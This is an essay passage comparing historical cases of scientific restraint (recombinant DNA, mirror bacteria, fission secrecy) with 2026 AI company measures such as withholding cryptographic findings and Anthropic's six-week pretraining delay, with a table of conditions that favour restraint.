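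Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977 a researcher at UCSF made an honest mistake and cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the authorities had not yet certified. When the scientists discovered the mistake on 4 February, they kept working with the bacteria and identified one that contained the insulin sequence. They eventually destroyed the bacteria. A colleague at UCSF complained that capitalism had damaged relations in the laboratory. It's impossible to tell whether these scientists continued for money, for credit or because they wanted to see the result.

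### Mirror bacteria

More recently, synthetic biologists decided against making mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Building a whole mirror cell would be a far greater achievement, and several scientists were working towards it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota.

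In December 2024, Adamala, who had already abandoned her own effort to build a mirror bacterium, and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build one. Immune systems identify bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. With so little to stop it, it might spread through people, animals and plants if it could find enough food. The group recommended that scientists not create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

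These scientists gave up an ambitious goal but kept most of their field. They did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, and a biologist can still try to build an artificial cell from ordinary molecules. Deciding where to stop has been difficult. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins, which could be useful in medicine, but it would also be an important step towards a mirror cell.

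In December 2026 the warning about mirror bacteria was only two years old, and it had estimated that making one would take at least a decade. The scientists who gave up the work did so while the goal was still remote. If curiosity is strongest when only one piece of a puzzle is missing, the hardest test of restraint will come when someone can make every part of a mirror cell and only has to assemble them.

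### Two kinds of restraint at AI companies

AI companies have recently tried both secrecy and delay. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which they plan to adopt for their own systems by the middle of 2027.

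The researchers are keeping results secret while the research continues, much as Breit's committee did. The companies announced no pause and cited Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. But the two companies control only themselves, whereas Breit could censor a whole country's physicists. If both companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, another laboratory might too.

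The secrecy should also be a fairly small burden, because it need last only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, which affected no systems in use, so there was less reason to hide them. The company seems able to hold back when it can say exactly whom a publication would hurt and when the danger will end.

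On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief could copy to steal the model. No security incident had prompted the delay, and he said he would extend it if needed.

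Amodei also promised an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and is a shorter version of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

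The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

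Nobody can check such forecasts yet. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, the delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic has given up very little progress. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate and Amodei could both be right, since a company can lose customers by releasing a model late even if its research has barely slowed.

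Investors did not seem alarmed by the news. Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, but one morning is weak evidence of what the delay will cost. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new measures to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

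In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay therefore only slows a project he still wants to finish, and is a much smaller sacrifice than Mertz made when she destroyed her molecules.

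### Which conditions helped

Scientists might find it easier to hold back when the danger is specific, the field is small and rivals agree. It might also help if they have another attractive problem to turn to and little money is at stake.

| Case | Specific danger | Small field | Agreement among rivals | Another attractive problem | Little money at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
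| Fission, 1939 | Yes, but many doubted it | Yes | No | Not needed, as research continued | Mostly | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in America | Not needed, as research continued | Yes | Secrecy lasted into the war |
| Wiener, 1947 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, for him | Lasted, but did not stop missiles |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Fairly | Yes, with some protests | Yes | At first | About seven months, then rules |
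| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Two years so far |
| AI and cryptography, 2026 | Yes | A few companies | Two companies | Not needed, as research continued | Yes, for these findings | Just begun |
| AI training delay, 2026 | Partly | A few companies | In words | Yes, safety research | No | At least six weeks |

Agreement among scientists seems to matter most when one defector can undo the others' restraint. Agreement is also the clearest difference between 1939 and 1940. Wiener didn't need others to agree because he was deciding only what he would contribute, as Joseph Rotblat was when he left Los Alamos.

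When a danger is specific, scientists can give up one experiment and keep the rest of their subject. Berg's letter named two kinds of experiment, and the opponents of mirror life named one kind of organism. But a specific danger is not enough to ensure restraint. Szilard's 1939 letter to Joliot-Curie also described one, and Joliot-Curie published his results anyway.

These cases can't prove a rule. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only seven rows, several of them nearly alike. The cases also influenced one another. Pollack compared his position in 1971 to that of physicists before the atomic bomb, and Time's *Doomsday* likened the 1974 moratorium to the secrecy of 1939. Most importantly, these are famous cases, and people remember public restraint. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea may leave no record, and one who goes ahead without thinking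 of holding back may not look like a case. A fair test would start with a list of dangerous problems and count how often scientists held back from each.

Subject to that caution, AI research meets some of the conditions for restraint. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, although they employ thousands of people. Researchers who leave capabilities work can turn to safety research, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is already moving a significant number of capabilities researchers into safety.

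AI companies have gone only part of the way towards agreement. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei within a day of his call for a slowdown in September, though the head of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. But supporting a slowdown commits a company to much less than a conditional pledge to stop would. Chinese companies are also rarely more than a year behind, by Amodei's estimate, so an agreement among American companies might not hold for long.

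A flaw that a model finds in a particular cipher poses a specific danger, but the danger from training a more capable model is much less specific, because the same improvement may help the model design a drug, write software and break into a computer. Researchers therefore can't give up only the dangerous part, as the biologists did in 1974.

AI research is furthest from meeting the last condition. When Berg and Mertz held back in 1971, nobody had founded a company to clone genes. Anthropic had already sold shares to the public when Amodei announced his delay. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive companies into "a race to the bottom".
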